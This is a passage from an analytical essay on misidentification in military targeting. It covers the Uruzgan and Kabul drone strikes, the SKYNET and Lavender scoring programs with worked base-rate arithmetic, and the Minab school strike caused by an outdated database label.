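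At 07:38 the controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The crew guessed about 12 years old without consulting the screeners, and settled on "adolescents". The screeners then agreed. The controller answered that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous, although the pilot had not said that either child was armed. About an hour later, the pilot told the helicopter crews who would carry out the strike to expect about 21 military-aged males (MAMs) and three rifles, but did not mention children. Air Force General Robert Otto, who led one of two investigations, concluded that the crew's faulty communications had allowed adolescents to be "transformed into military aged males".

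Holder points out that nothing on the ground changed during the two minutes in which the description shifted from children to adolescents. The ground commander defended the emphasis on age, saying that the Afghan forces he worked with included fighters as young as 12. That shows that a child of that age could fight, but the legal question was whether these children were taking part in hostilities.

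The crew interpreted the vehicles' movements in the same way. At about 06:50 two American jets flew over, and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The controller thought they might be avoiding contact or "flanking" (moving round to attack from the side). A screener messaged the crew that the vehicles were too far away to be flanking. The crew replied that the jets had frightened the people in the vehicles, but did not pass on her assessment and kept looking for a road the vehicles could take back to Khod. The pilot later called this "the most conservative call" because it put the safety of the troops first. In effect, he had set a low threshold for calling the vehicles hostile, which put the passengers at greater risk.

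When the passengers stopped for dawn prayers, one crew member took it as a sign that they were Taliban, although any devout Muslim might have stopped to pray. Investigators later asked the controller whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the attack, and he answered, "Travelled north". By then, driving towards Khod looked like an attack and driving west looked like flanking, so the passengers were unlikely to do anything that could have cleared them.

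### Objections that did not reach the commander

A military lawyer also had doubts. Officers at the special operations headquarters in Kandahar consulted him shortly after 08:00, and he asked how far the vehicles were from the team. The distance was 12.8 kilometres. He saw no hostile act or hostile intent in the video and was concerned about the children. He recommended a show of force instead of a strike. The headquarters decided to send helicopters to stop and search the vehicles.

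Meanwhile, a more senior officer at Bagram had telephoned to press for a strike. He believed the convoy was still approaching Khod, and had missed a symbol on the video display that showed it heading south-west. The ground commander did not know about the plan to search the vehicles. He had received new intercepts suggesting that two groups of fighters were joining forces, took the convoy to be one of them, and feared encirclement. He said he told Kandahar he was about to approve the strike, but an officer there insisted that the headquarters would have stopped him if it had known. The investigators could not determine whether he had told Kandahar, because their transcripts of the commander's reports ended almost two hours before the strike.

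At about 08:45 two helicopters destroyed the vehicles. The crews stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured clothing they associated with women. US troops found no weapons. The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and had travelled together in the dark for safety. They spoke Dari, while the people heard on the intercepts spoke Pashto.

The number of dead is still uncertain. Holder reports that the military's investigations counted 15 or 16, while village elders named 23. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 killed and 12 injured. According to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*, the special operations headquarters at first refused to report that civilians had probably died, even though the drone's video showed women and children at the scene.

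Army General Timothy McHale, who led the other investigation, blamed the crew's inaccurate reporting and poorly functioning command posts. He wrote that everyone involved had assumed that all adult males, and even teenagers old enough to fight, were legitimate targets. The strike had all three faults even though no machine had recommended a target: this assumption made the category too coarse, the passengers were wrongly labelled as Taliban, and the ground commander and helicopter crews relied on descriptions they could not easily check.

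McHale found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement, according to Holder, but he also concluded that the commands had enough information to see that the vehicles posed no imminent threat. These findings are hard to reconcile, but the American rules left unusual room for interpretation. Under them, "imminent" did not necessarily mean immediate, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010) notes that they let US forces take a broader view of hostile intent than ISAF's rules did. Those involved in the Uruzgan strike estimated that the convoy could have reached Khod in 15 minutes to three hours.

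General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the coalition forces, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. He also banned the term "military-age male", as McHale had recommended over the objections of senior Special Forces officers. Type Investigations found the phrase in military documents written after the ban. Banning the term would not have helped much if soldiers still assumed that any man of fighting age was probably an insurgent.

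Holder argues that the crew treated the rules as a list of things to find (weapons, adult men and tactical movement) and so paid too little attention to who the passengers were. The transcripts support this reading of Uruzgan, but Holder acknowledges that a single case can't show how common the problem is. The initial suspicion was understandable, since the team was in a dangerous area and had intercepted talk of an attack, but hours of contrary evidence did too little to weaken it.

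### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, American forces were trying to prevent another attack like the one that killed 13 Americans at the airport three days earlier. US intelligence had warned that militants might use a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. According to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, a strike cell in Qatar mistook Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, for a threat and followed his white Corolla around Kabul.

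The cell made a series of assumptions about Ahmadi over eight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. He spent the day driving colleagues around, collecting a laptop and loading containers of water to take home. The cell already believed that his car was part of a bomb plot, so it mistook his visits for meetings with accomplices and the containers for explosives. Longer surveillance should have made a mistake easier to discover, but it also gave the cell more innocent actions to misinterpret.

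A drone fired on the car when Ahmadi reached home. The strike killed three men and seven children. The Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes* lists three of Ahmadi's children among the dead, one of them an adult. The two youngest victims it names were two and three years old. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that video from two minutes before launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody watching in real time had noticed.

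Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part directly. He attributed the deaths to "execution errors" combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that fit an existing belief. He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. He left the question of discipline to the chain of command. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his findings.

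A tragic mistake can be lawful under the Rendulic rule, but attackers must still verify their targets. Eight hours of surveillance is weak verification if the watchers mainly use it to support their first suspicion. Outsiders cannot judge how far this happened in Kabul because the full investigation is secret, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021).

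The categories were less of a problem in Kabul than in Uruzgan. A man driving a car bomb towards the airport would have been a lawful target, so the main fault was that the strike cell misclassified Ahmadi. A more precise label, such as "car bomber", would not have helped him.

### What AI would have to improve on

These errors were part of a wider pattern. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a study for the Joint Staff, found that misidentification was the primary cause of civilian casualties inflicted by coalition forces in Afghanistan. Troops often inferred hostile intent from behaviour that merely looked suspicious, such as digging beside a road. An AI system therefore doesn't need to be perfect to make fewer mistakes than people do.

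But people can also improve. The same study reports that civilian casualties fell after commanders introduced better guidance and training from 2009, with no apparent harm to the mission and no increase in friendly casualties. The Uruzgan strike happened during this period, so the reforms did not prevent every disaster. Still, a fair test would compare software with well-trained crews who have good procedures, rather than with the crew that made the worst known mistakes.

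Software might have interrupted both strikes. In Kabul, a program that detected people in the video might have flagged the child two minutes before launch, perhaps in time to stop the strike. In Uruzgan, a program could have tracked the growing distance from Khod, kept the original reports of children on record, and required the crew to give a reason before dropping them. But the video there was fairly poor, and a program sensitive enough to find every child would probably have raised false alarms that crews might learn to ignore.

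A correct warning also has to reach someone who will act on it. The direction of travel was already on the screen at Bagram, and the airliner's true altitude was on a console aboard the Vincennes. Trained analysts accurately reported children to the Uruzgan crew, who disputed the reports. A software warning would have been more useful if it had also gone straight to the ground commander, without depending on the crew to pass it on.

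Software could also supply the first suspicion. If a program that scores people from their phone data had marked Ahmadi as a likely militant, the strike cell would have had another reason to see his errands as preparations for an attack. The cell might then have taken the video as independent confirmation of the score, even though the score had shaped how they interpreted the video. If developers trained such a program on strike records that counted unidentified dead men as combatants, it would learn to label similar men as combatants, and a test against the same records would count those labels as correct.

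## Scoring people as suspected militants: SKYNET and Lavender

Intelligence agencies have used software to score whole populations for resemblance to known militants. The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried this on phone records from Pakistan with a program called SKYNET, and the Israeli military has done it in Gaza with one called Lavender. The NSA's slides give error rates for SKYNET but don't show what the agency did with the results. Israeli officers have described how the army acted on high Lavender ratings, but the army disputes their account.

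### How SKYNET scored phones

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) contains the SKYNET slides from June 2012, which Edward Snowden leaked. They describe a search for couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The analysts used metadata, which records when and where people use their phones and whom they contact, but not what they say.

The program measured about 80 features of each phone's use. Couriers' phones, for example, connected to more cell towers than most Pakistani phones, because couriers travelled more. Ars Technica's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016) reports that the program also flagged people who turned off their phones or swapped SIM cards or handsets. The program worked out who travelled together, shared contacts or stayed overnight with friends.

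Many people do these things for innocent reasons, and the slides include a likely example. The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His slide lists his employer but also labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. He has denied belonging to either. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) notes that Zaidan often travelled to conflict areas to report. A journalist who meets militants in remote places will use a phone much as a courier does.

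The analysts had only seven known courier phones. They removed one at a time, trained the program on the other six, and compared the removed phone's score with those of 100,000 random Pakistani phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. Their first method compared each phone with an average of the known couriers. When set to find half the couriers, it also flagged 20 percent of the random phones. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, found half the couriers while flagging only 0.18 percent of the random phones.

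The analysts then added training examples by taking phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" and keeping those with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding them cut the false-positive rate to 0.008 percent. But a phone number in such a report may not belong to a courier, and choosing numbers by their travel patterns would train the program to flag travellers.

These rates are also less certain than they look, because half of seven couriers is only three or four phones. The statistician Patrick Ball called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of how the agency trained the program, according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. The analysts did keep each courier's phone out of the training data when they tested the program on that phone, but seven couriers from one network may share habits that other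 couriers lack.

### What 0.18 percent means across 55 million phones

The NSA ran the program on about 55 million phones. A false-positive rate of 0.18 percent would wrongly flag about 99,000 of them, and even 0.008 percent would wrongly flag 4,400. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were, but if they used 1,000 phones, the program would find 500 of them at either rate. At 0.18 percent, about one flagged phone in 200 would belong to a courier, and at 0.008 percent, about one in ten.

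The figure of 99,000 counts phones, and some people own several. It is the number of phones the threshold would select, and the slides don't show that the NSA ever made such a list. They describe a ranking, and analysts examined the phones at the top. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already "tasked", meaning the NSA was monitoring them. A random selection of 500 would have included fewer than one, so the ranking was far better than chance. But the slides don't establish who used the other 479, and a tasked phone may belong to someone an analyst had wrongly suspected.

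No public evidence ties a SKYNET score directly to a strike. Ars Technica's headline suggested thousands of innocent deaths because American drones were killing people in Pakistan at the time. But Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* cautions that outsiders do not know whether the NSA refined the tool, abandoned it or used it. If analysts used the scores to decide whose phone to examine next, a false positive invaded someone's privacy, but it would have led to deaths only if officials had treated the score as grounds for an attack.

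Even a correct "courier" label would not settle whether someone may lawfully be attacked. A courier might carry orders for an attack or only family letters, and under the ICRC's guidance a member of an armed group who has no fighting role is still a civilian. The category may be useful for surveillance but too coarse for deciding whom to kill.

### Base rates and thresholds

SKYNET's numbers are extreme because couriers are so rare, but the same problem arises with larger groups. In a hypothetical territory with one million adults, 3 percent, or 30,000, are fighters. A program that detects 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else would flag 27,000 fighters and 19,400 of the 970,000 other adults. Only 58 percent of the people flagged would be fighters, although the program classifies 98 percent of non-fighters correctly.

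The general formula is:

share of flagged people who are fighters = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here *b* is the base rate of fighters, *d* is the share of fighters detected, and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of non-fighters whom the program flags. If the base rate in the example fell from 3 percent to 0.3 percent, the same program would flag 2,700 fighters and 19,940 other people, so only 12 percent of those on the list would be fighters. An army that tests a program in a militant stronghold and then uses it in a quiet town should expect fighters to make up a much smaller share of the list, even if *d* and *f* stay the same.

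The threshold matters as well. The table keeps the base rate at 3 percent and uses invented error rates for three thresholds.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of list who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (70% detected, 0.5% false positives) | 21,000 | 4,850 | 81% |
| Middle (90% detected, 2% false positives) | 27,000 | 19,400 | 58% |
| Low (95% detected, 5% false positives) | 28,500 | 48,500 | 37% |

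Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 30,600 people to the list, of whom only 1,500, or about 5 percent, are fighters. A commander who hears that 37 percent of the people on the whole list are fighters may not realise that the share is much lower among the people added by the lower threshold.

### Lavender's ratings

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, first described the Israeli system in detail. The article relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and spoke anonymously. According to them, Lavender analysed data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. People with high ratings became potential targets.

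Legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and computer scientist Rainer Rehak describe the method as "positive-unlabeled learning" in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview based partly on journalists' investigations. Developers give the program examples of confirmed militants and a large population whose status nobody has checked, but no confirmed civilians. The program then rates how closely each person resembles the confirmed militants. A rating of 80 therefore need not mean an 80 percent chance of being a militant. To convert ratings into probabilities, the developers would need to know roughly how many militants the unchecked population contains, which they can only estimate.

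Lavender's features are not public. Commentators often cite membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or frequent changes of phone or address, as examples. Abraham took these examples from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The book recommends building such a system but does not mention Lavender.

The army decided to widen its target list before it relied on the program to fill it. In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and it cross-checked the evidence on each one first. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever their rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it needed a quick way to find tens of thousands of people.

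About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the program had chosen someone. For suspected junior militants, the officers said, the only required check on the label was that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. A senior officer whom the article calls B. listened to the person's voice and spent about 20 seconds on each target. He said he contributed nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval".

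Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked the people on the lists and alerted an officer when they appeared to have entered their family homes, which the air force then bombed. Two of the sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. One officer said he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

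Some of the officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that in war there was no time to build a case against every junior militant, so the army had to accept some mistakes. B.'s argument has some merit, since the drone crews in Uruzgan and Kabul misjudged people without software, and fear or grief can distort a soldier's judgement. But the argument supports using the program only if the program makes fewer mistakes than careful analysts would, and no public comparison shows that it does.

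### A threshold that moved with demand

The officers described a threshold that varied. B. said that Lavender marked 37,000 people "at its peak", but that the number kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the army defined the term more broadly, the program began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. On days without enough targets, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were demanding more targets.

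If this is accurate, lowering the threshold could have made a man with a rating of 70 a target overnight, even though he had done nothing new and the army had learned nothing new about him. The change looks like a technical setting, but it would have been a policy decision to accept a greater risk of killing someone like him by mistake. It would also have made the list less accurate, because the people it added would have been those with the weakest evidence against them.

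Political pressure to find targets was strong from the start of the war. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) cites a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff reported that the army had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000. These totals don't show how many targets came from Lavender, because the army had other sources, including the Gospel, a program that marks buildings.

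### What the 10 percent error figure measures

The staff checked people whom Lavender had already selected and found that about one in ten did not belong on the list. Many accounts report this as an error rate of 10 percent, which is easy to confuse with a false-positive rate, the share of all non-militants whom the program wrongly marks. If 10 percent of 37,000 marked people were errors, Lavender would have wrongly marked 3,700 of well over two million non-militants, a false-positive rate of about 0.16 percent. A false-positive rate of 10 percent would mean that it wrongly marked more than 200,000.

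The sample gives an estimate of how many people on Lavender's list were wrongly marked, which is the more useful figure for a commander deciding whether to rely on it. But the sample doesn't show how many militants Lavender missed, and the estimate applies only to the threshold in use when the staff took the sample.

For that reason, the figure of 3,700 is uncertain too. A Lieber Institute post combines "at least 37,000" recommendations with the 10 percent error rate to conclude that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. This is plausible, but Abraham's article gives 37,000 as the peak and does not say that the staff drew their sample from that list. If Lavender marked 37,000 people only after the army had lowered the threshold, the share of errors among them was probably higher than in the sample.

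The 10 percent figure also depends on what the staff counted as an error. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting there, so it employed police officers, clerks and rescue workers. According to Abraham, the staff tested for "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than having a fighting role. Suppose that 90 of 100 marked people have some tie to Hamas and 25 of those 90 do purely civilian work. Working from the same correct facts, staff who check for affiliation will report ten errors, while a lawyer who applies the ICRC's test of continuous combat function will report 35.

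The same uncertainty affected the training data. A source who had worked with the data science team said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers as examples. The program would then tend to mark other people with similar phone use as operatives. Staff who checked the sample using the same loose definition would have counted many of them as correctly marked.

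Lavender also made mistakes unrelated to how a militant was defined. It sometimes marked relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. B. said that most errors arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. The check for a male voice could not catch these errors because the new user was also male.

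### The army's denial and later evidence

The Israeli military rejected these claims when +972 put them to it. It denied having a kill list of the kind described and said that its systems were only "auxiliary tools". It said that its directives and international law require an analyst to verify each target independently, and that it assesses each target individually and considers the expected harm to civilians.

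In both accounts, software processes the data first, but they differ on what people do next. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the software as the military describes it to a specialised search engine that collects information for analysts. Officers could also have ignored or weakened a requirement for independent verification under pressure, so the denial could be accurate about the rules and the testimony accurate about what officers did.

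A December 2024 Washington Post article, republished by the NZ Herald, supports part of the +972 report. It says that Lavender lets the military quickly produce large numbers of potential targets by using a percentage score to predict whether a Palestinian belongs to a militant group, which is more than a search engine does. The Post also reported that several officers in the intelligence division had long worried that machine learning concealed underlying flaws. Reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived. A commander who can't tell whether a claim came from an analyst or a program has less reason to ask the right questions about it.

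More testimony appeared in September 2026 with the documentary *NAZA*, whose title is a Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. According to Abraham and Szor (2026), *‘NAZA’*, the film's directors interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. They write that in many cases the intended target turned out not to be in the house. The group is larger than the original six, but the film is not a fully independent check on the first report, because Abraham worked on both and the investigative articles had already used some of the film's interviews.

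The military again rejected the allegations. In an IDF statement of 11 September, it objected that nobody could verify who the anonymous witnesses were or whether they had served in the army. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports its position that trained people make the decisions. In a longer rebuttal on 1 October, the military denied that it let AI select targets or ignored the outcomes of strikes, according to Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026).

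Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, argues that intelligence officers see only an early stage. Strike planners, commanders, air force staff and military lawyers then choose the weapon and timing or cancel the strike. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that its witnesses included people involved in operations and final authorisation. Zlochin is right that an intelligence officer's 20-second check need not be the only human review before a strike, and B. himself said that an examination of collateral damage followed. But the later reviewers may accept the label without questioning it, as staff mostly do in the middle phases of the American targeting cycle.

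How long intelligence officers spent checking each target is still disputed. The figure of 20 seconds comes from B.'s description of his own routine, and no public records show how typical it was. He also said he handled dozens of targets a day. Checking 36 targets would take 12 minutes at 20 seconds each, or three hours at five minutes each. Officers had other work to do, but on these numbers the short check looks more like a choice about priorities than an unavoidable result of the volume of targets.

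Accounts of how long the practice lasted are also hard to reconcile. Abraham reports that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. But one of the officers, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, while another said that a few weeks later the tracking list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. The public evidence also doesn't show how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked, or how many of the dead Lavender had wrongly marked.

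Casualty figures cannot establish Lavender's error rate. +972, Local Call and the Guardian obtained figures from an Israeli army database of militants it believed it had killed. Their report, which appears in AURDIP's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, compares them with the 53,000 deaths that Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded by May 2025. By that comparison, more than 83 percent of the dead were civilians, even if every "probable" militant in the database was a real one. This percentage doesn't measure Lavender's errors, because many strikes had no connection with Lavender, and a bomb that kills a correctly identified militant and six members of his family adds six civilian deaths without any mistake in the label.

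### Precautions at each stage

Errors can begin before an officer approves a target and continue afterwards, though much of the public argument concerns that officer. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025, Cambridge University Press) uses the reported version of Lavender and Where's Daddy? as an example, without assuming that the report is accurate. Wolf divides the process into legal qualification, classification, and identification and location, and argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies throughout.

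In legal qualification, people decide which groups the law permits them to attack. Wolf finds no sign that Lavender or any similar program was used for this. If officials decide that all "Hamas operatives" are lawful targets and the term includes rescue workers, the program will mark rescue workers even if it makes no technical mistakes, and a more accurate program will mark them more reliably. To prevent this, lawyers and commanders have to define the class narrowly enough, and the developers' training examples have to match the definition.

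Wolf distinguishes features that make someone a lawful target from proxies that merely tend to accompany them. Frequently changing phones cannot make a person a target, although it may be weak evidence of something that can, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group. Wolf writes that Israel reportedly used such proxies, but the +972 article attributes those examples to the Unit 8200 book. A uniform is also usually a strong proxy. Where fighters wear no uniform, a program may combine many weak proxies into stronger evidence, but the result is still only a probability.

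Before any operator sees a name, an army can compare the program with slower human methods and choose whichever makes fewer mistakes. It can also measure how many people the chosen features would wrongly mark, and look for better features or raise the threshold. Wolf gives an example in which 99 percent of the people who match a profile completely are real targets, but only half of all targets match it completely. Wolf calls the one percent of wrong matches the "rate of false positives", although it is a share of the people marked, not of all non-targets. Commanders need to know which of these a developer means before they accept such a figure, because the same percentage could put a few hundred civilians on the list or tens of thousands.

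After the program produces a name, an operator can review some of the data behind it to judge whether the result makes sense, or look for evidence the program did not use. The reported check that a target was male is of the second kind. It would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male nurse or a teenage son with his father's phone. A useful additional check would have to address the mistakes the program makes, for example by establishing who has been using the phone that week. Experiments test how well people who receive machine advice notice such errors.

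Precautions take time and staff, and can mean missed targets. Wolf considers a precaution feasible, and therefore required, when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 people would take 18,500 hours, or about 46 days for 50 analysts working eight hours a day. An army under attack might reasonably regard that as too slow for an urgent threat. Skipping the work is harder to justify for a junior militant at home with his family, since by the officers' own account he posed little immediate danger and a mistake could kill a whole household. The benefit of precautions also depends on the error rate, because halving the errors saves far more lives if 20 in 100 marked people are civilians than if one in 100 is.

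Even with a perfect list, an attack can go wrong when soldiers try to find the person, because the device or building they use to find him is another proxy. Wolf recalls that attackers bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war because they mistook it for a different building. If a program tracks a militant through his phone and he has lent it to his brother, the bomb kills the brother even though the militant was labelled correctly. Human Rights Watch (2024) asks whether mobile phone location data alone is accurate enough for targeted strikes. If 90 percent of the people on a list were lawful targets, the tracker found the right person 90 percent of the time, and these errors were independent, 81 percent of strikes would be aimed at the place where a lawful target actually was.

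Confirming the person's identity and presence shortly before the strike, with a camera or another source independent of the phone, would reduce such errors, but it would not make the home a good place to attack. Wolf observes that striking a target there appears to maximise harm to bystanders, which the law covers under a separate duty to minimise incidental harm. An army could verify its target properly and still breach this second duty, because the family are civilians whoever the target is.

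## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American missile attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US officers had the building labelled as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. That label was in effect applied to everyone inside, though no analyst had scored these people or followed them on video. The label had once been correct, but at least one American analyst had noticed years before the attack that it no longer was.

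### The morning of the strike

Saturday is a school day in Iran, and hundreds of pupils were probably in the building at about 9:40, when staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran. According to a reconstruction by the news agency AP, the staff decided to send the children home and phoned their parents. A resident told Amnesty International (2026) that the calls began at around 10:00. The provincial governor said the strike happened at 10:45. One father collected his 10-year-old son and offered a lift to two relatives aged six and seven, who said that their own father was on his way. He heard the explosions ten minutes later.

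Some of the pupils were children of Guard officers who worked on the base, and others came from local families. A parent's job does not affect a child's protection under the law of war.

It is unclear how many missiles hit the school. Just Security describes three hits in quick succession, the second on a prayer room where the principal had sheltered pupils after the first. Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths, reports that two or more missiles hit the school and an adjacent pharmacy. AP could not verify how many hit the school but found that the attack had struck at least five buildings in the compound. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the attackers used highly accurate guided weapons, so the missiles probably hit the school because someone had aimed them at it, rather than because of a malfunction.

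Counts of the dead also differ. Eleven days after the strike, Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, reported at least 175 deaths. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports a lower count by Minab's prosecutor.

| Who counted | Deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors on the day, according to AP | At least 108 | The doctors thought this was too low |
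| Minab's prosecutor, according to Shalev | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, 7 parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician (these add up to 155) |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 157 identified, including 123 children |
| Iranian state media, according to AP | 168 | Mostly children |
| Turse | At least 175 | No breakdown |

The Airwars figure is the best documented, because its researchers spent months establishing the identities of the dead. Iran's government made 168, the top of Airwars's range, a symbol, and the country's footballers wore the number on golden pins when they arrived at the World Cup. This symbolic use does not make the number false. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report, Cohen attributes a count of 168 children and 14 adults to Iranian state media. This is probably a mistake, since AP and OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human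 Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) both treat 168 as the total.

### How a school kept a military label

The building was originally part of the naval base. Just Security dates the separation to between 2013 and 2016, when the Iranians put up a fence, removed watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. By that account, the dividing walls were complete by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image already showed a football pitch and playground markings. The school was also easy to find online. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti,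 2026).

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to US military commands, did not change its entry for the building. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation, explains why such entries go out of date. The official target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s, data on targets in Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

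In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at Minab and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to MIDB. A US official similarly told AP that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, but that the information did not spread widely enough among military and intelligence staffs. From then on, the US government had the right label in one computer system and the wrong label in another, and the officers who developed targets used the second system. Staff reviewed the building several times, according to The Decoder, but nobody updated the database.

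The 2019 note never reached the people who needed it because of a fault in how the systems were connected. Nobody is known to have disputed the note, whereas in Uruzgan the drone crew had read the analysts' reports of children and disputed them. Better judgement at headquarters could not have corrected the fault at Minab unless someone had looked at the site again.

The age of the satellite pictures only partly explains the strike. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If a 2018 image already showed a football pitch and a playground, a 2019 image should have shown them too. In that case, either nobody looked at the image carefully or someone did and failed to recognise a school. Albergotti's sources describe the changes as subtle, but a brightly painted playground is fairly good evidence of children.

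The main fault was therefore a wrong label. American targeting doctrine already has a suitable category for schools, the no-strike list. Giving a whole compound a single label may also have contributed, because one label is too coarse if a building inside has become a school. AP's assessment of satellite images places the school inside the same walled compound as the Guard base, and US databases had listed the compound as a military site for years.

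### From the database to the launch

The base was a deliberate target, one that planners select in advance. Albergotti reports that it probably came from a US target list compiled over decades and maintained by US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East. According to Just Security, CENTCOM officers reportedly created the coordinates for the strike from the DIA's data. They had several opportunities to discover the mistake.

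CNN reported that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and approved strikes including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

CENTCOM also had the option of asking intelligence agencies to vet the target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. CENTCOM did review its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested this vetting. Staff might consider a building on a known naval base too obvious a target to vet.

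Human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to Albergotti's sources. They would have requested the software best at finding changes, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel, only if they had already noticed something odd. Albergotti concludes that people with outdated information had little reason to doubt the label.

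The no-strike list should have been another safeguard. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, told AP that people there knew the list was out of date. Military lawyers also check targets, but as Just Security points out, a legal review based on the DIA's old classification would not have exposed the error.

Multiple checks add little protection if each person starts from the same database entry. If a lawyer and a weapons planner both read there that a building is a barracks, they have not confirmed it independently. The most useful check would have used a separate source, such as a current satellite photograph or an ordinary map search. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's early AI program, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that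 targeting had declined as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill its posts.

### What the Maven Smart System does

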